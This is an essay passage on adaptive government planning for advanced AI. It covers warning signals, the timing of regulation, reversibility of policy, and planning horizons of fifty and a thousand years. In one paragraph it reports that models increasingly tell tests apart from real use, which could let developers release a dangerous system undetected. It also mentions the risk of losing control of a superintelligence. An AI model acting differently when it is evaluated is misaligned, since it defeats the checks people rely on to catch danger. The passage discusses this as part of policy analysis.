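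### Whether the warning comes in time

In the example with three policies, testing scores 60 in the dangerous future only because the tests reveal the danger in time. If they miss it, the score falls to 0, and testing is then no better than no new rules in any future and worse in two. That leaves no new rules or a ban, and the choice between them depends on the forecast that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. If we again leave out the future in which progress stalls, the ban has the higher expected score only for people who put the chance of sudden danger above about 53%.

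*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives two examples of warning signs that should make planners reconsider any assumption that AGI is far off. One is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and the other is AI systems taking over more than half of AI research. A two-week project is about 80 hours of work. If the time horizons METR measures keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best public models will go from a horizon of 27 hours to one of 80 hours in about six months.

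Suppose a government waits for that signal and then needs 18 months to pass a law and hire inspectors. By the time the inspectors start work, time horizons will have grown another 32-fold, to more than a year of full-time work. If they doubled only every seven months, they would grow about sixfold in that time. The government therefore has to choose an earlier signal, and it can't tell how much earlier without a forecast of how fast time horizons will grow.

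Policy needs a forecast that reaches only about as far ahead as the government takes to respond. One-year forecasts of AI have been fairly good, unlike most longer ones. The best argument for adaptive planning is that it replaces a fifty-year forecast, which nobody can make well, with a series of short ones that people can check and correct. This advantage shrinks if progress speeds up, because more would change before the government could respond.

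People also have to agree that a signal has appeared. A system might complete a two-week project half the time long before it can do so reliably. In Bengio and colleagues' figures for 2025, the longest tasks that systems could complete were 2.5 hours at a 50% success rate, but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. If that gap stayed the same, the stricter version of the signal would come eight to ten months later, even at the faster doubling rate. A company that expected to lose money from a halt would have a strong reason to insist on the stricter version. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI companies already publish different danger thresholds, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a company has crossed its own.

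Mengesha and colleagues at RAND also distrust automatic triggers because AI systems have passed professional exams and other milestones that would have seemed remarkable a few years earlier, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They would rather use such signs to inform officials' judgement than commit anyone in advance to a response. That avoids overreacting to a badly chosen test, but it also lets officials keep waiting for the next sign. They want regular reviews at agreed points, but deliberately don't say when a government should start paying for abilities that it might need only later. Deciding when to start is the part of the method that matters most for an unpredictable technology, and it is still the least developed.

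There might also be no clear signal. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so developers could release a dangerous system without detecting the danger. Yet inconclusive tests can be useful if people treat them as warnings. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

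### Whether people can undo their mistakes

Adaptive planning also requires that people survive their mistakes and can correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash cost some investors money, but the market survived, and regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Yudkowsky and Soares think that losing control of a superintelligence would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

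Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by forecasting that AI will not suddenly leap far ahead of people, so they see no need to picture a world beyond the one they describe. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Their approach is reasonable if AI develops gradually enough for people to prepare for each stage during the one before it. But they can do without a forecast of the distant future only because they are fairly confident about the speed of change.

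They also expect compromise to fail on the most disputed measures. Letting only a few people control powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it would increase their power and leave everyone dependent on the same systems. They cautiously support open releases, which could make a superintelligence harder to contain because governments can't recall a model once people everywhere have downloaded it. Their support is therefore a bet on the future they consider more likely.

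People who favour a ban are also making a bet. A government can repeal a ban that proves unnecessary, so a temporary ban is easier to reverse than an open release, but that doesn't show that the ban is worth what people would lose in the meantime. A robust policy is harder to find when an unnecessary ban would delay medical progress by years and failing to impose a necessary one might lead to an existential catastrophe.

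The RAND paper acknowledges that its recommendations may come too late. Some leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and many of the institutions the paper proposes would not be ready by then. It concludes that governments should start now with whatever they can do quickly.

### Fifty years and a thousand

Governments can plan for the next fifty years in stages. Lempert and colleagues set targets only ten years ahead in their environmental example, and they think long-term planning should be about the options that present actions leave to later generations. For AI, a government could maintain a permanent testing body, review its rules on a fixed schedule, and avoid commitments that its successors could not reverse. It wouldn't need to know what AI will be able to do in 2076, as long as each stage left people able to plan the next.

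Long-term policies have sometimes succeeded. Lempert and colleagues cite the Western plan to contain Soviet communism until it collapsed from its own contradictions, which worked after forty years almost exactly as intended. They give some of the credit to luck, and note that the world came alarmingly close to nuclear war. The planners had to be right that the collapse would come, though they didn't need to know when. We can learn little about how often such plans fail from an example chosen because it succeeded.

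Over 1,000 years, most of the method stops working. Lempert and colleagues hope that a long enough list of futures will include one close to what happens. But Hanson's planners in the year 1000 could have listed wars, famines and dynasties for ever without describing anything like a computer, and nobody can score a policy in a future they can't describe. An institution would also have to keep watching for the signals, and one with even a 1% chance of closing each year would almost certainly not last that long. The RAND centre that published the method deals with questions 35 to 200 years ahead.

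Looking 1,000 years ahead can still affect which risks a government decides to study. A danger with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year looks negligible to someone planning for the next two years, but if it persisted, it would have about a 1% chance of happening over 1,000 years. That might justify some research now, if it could reduce the danger or people could pass on what they learned.

Present planners can do little for people in the year 3000 beyond avoiding extinction and harmful lock-in during the coming decades, so that later generations can make their own plans. This requires judging which present choices are irreversible, but not forecasting what machines will be able to do in 3000.
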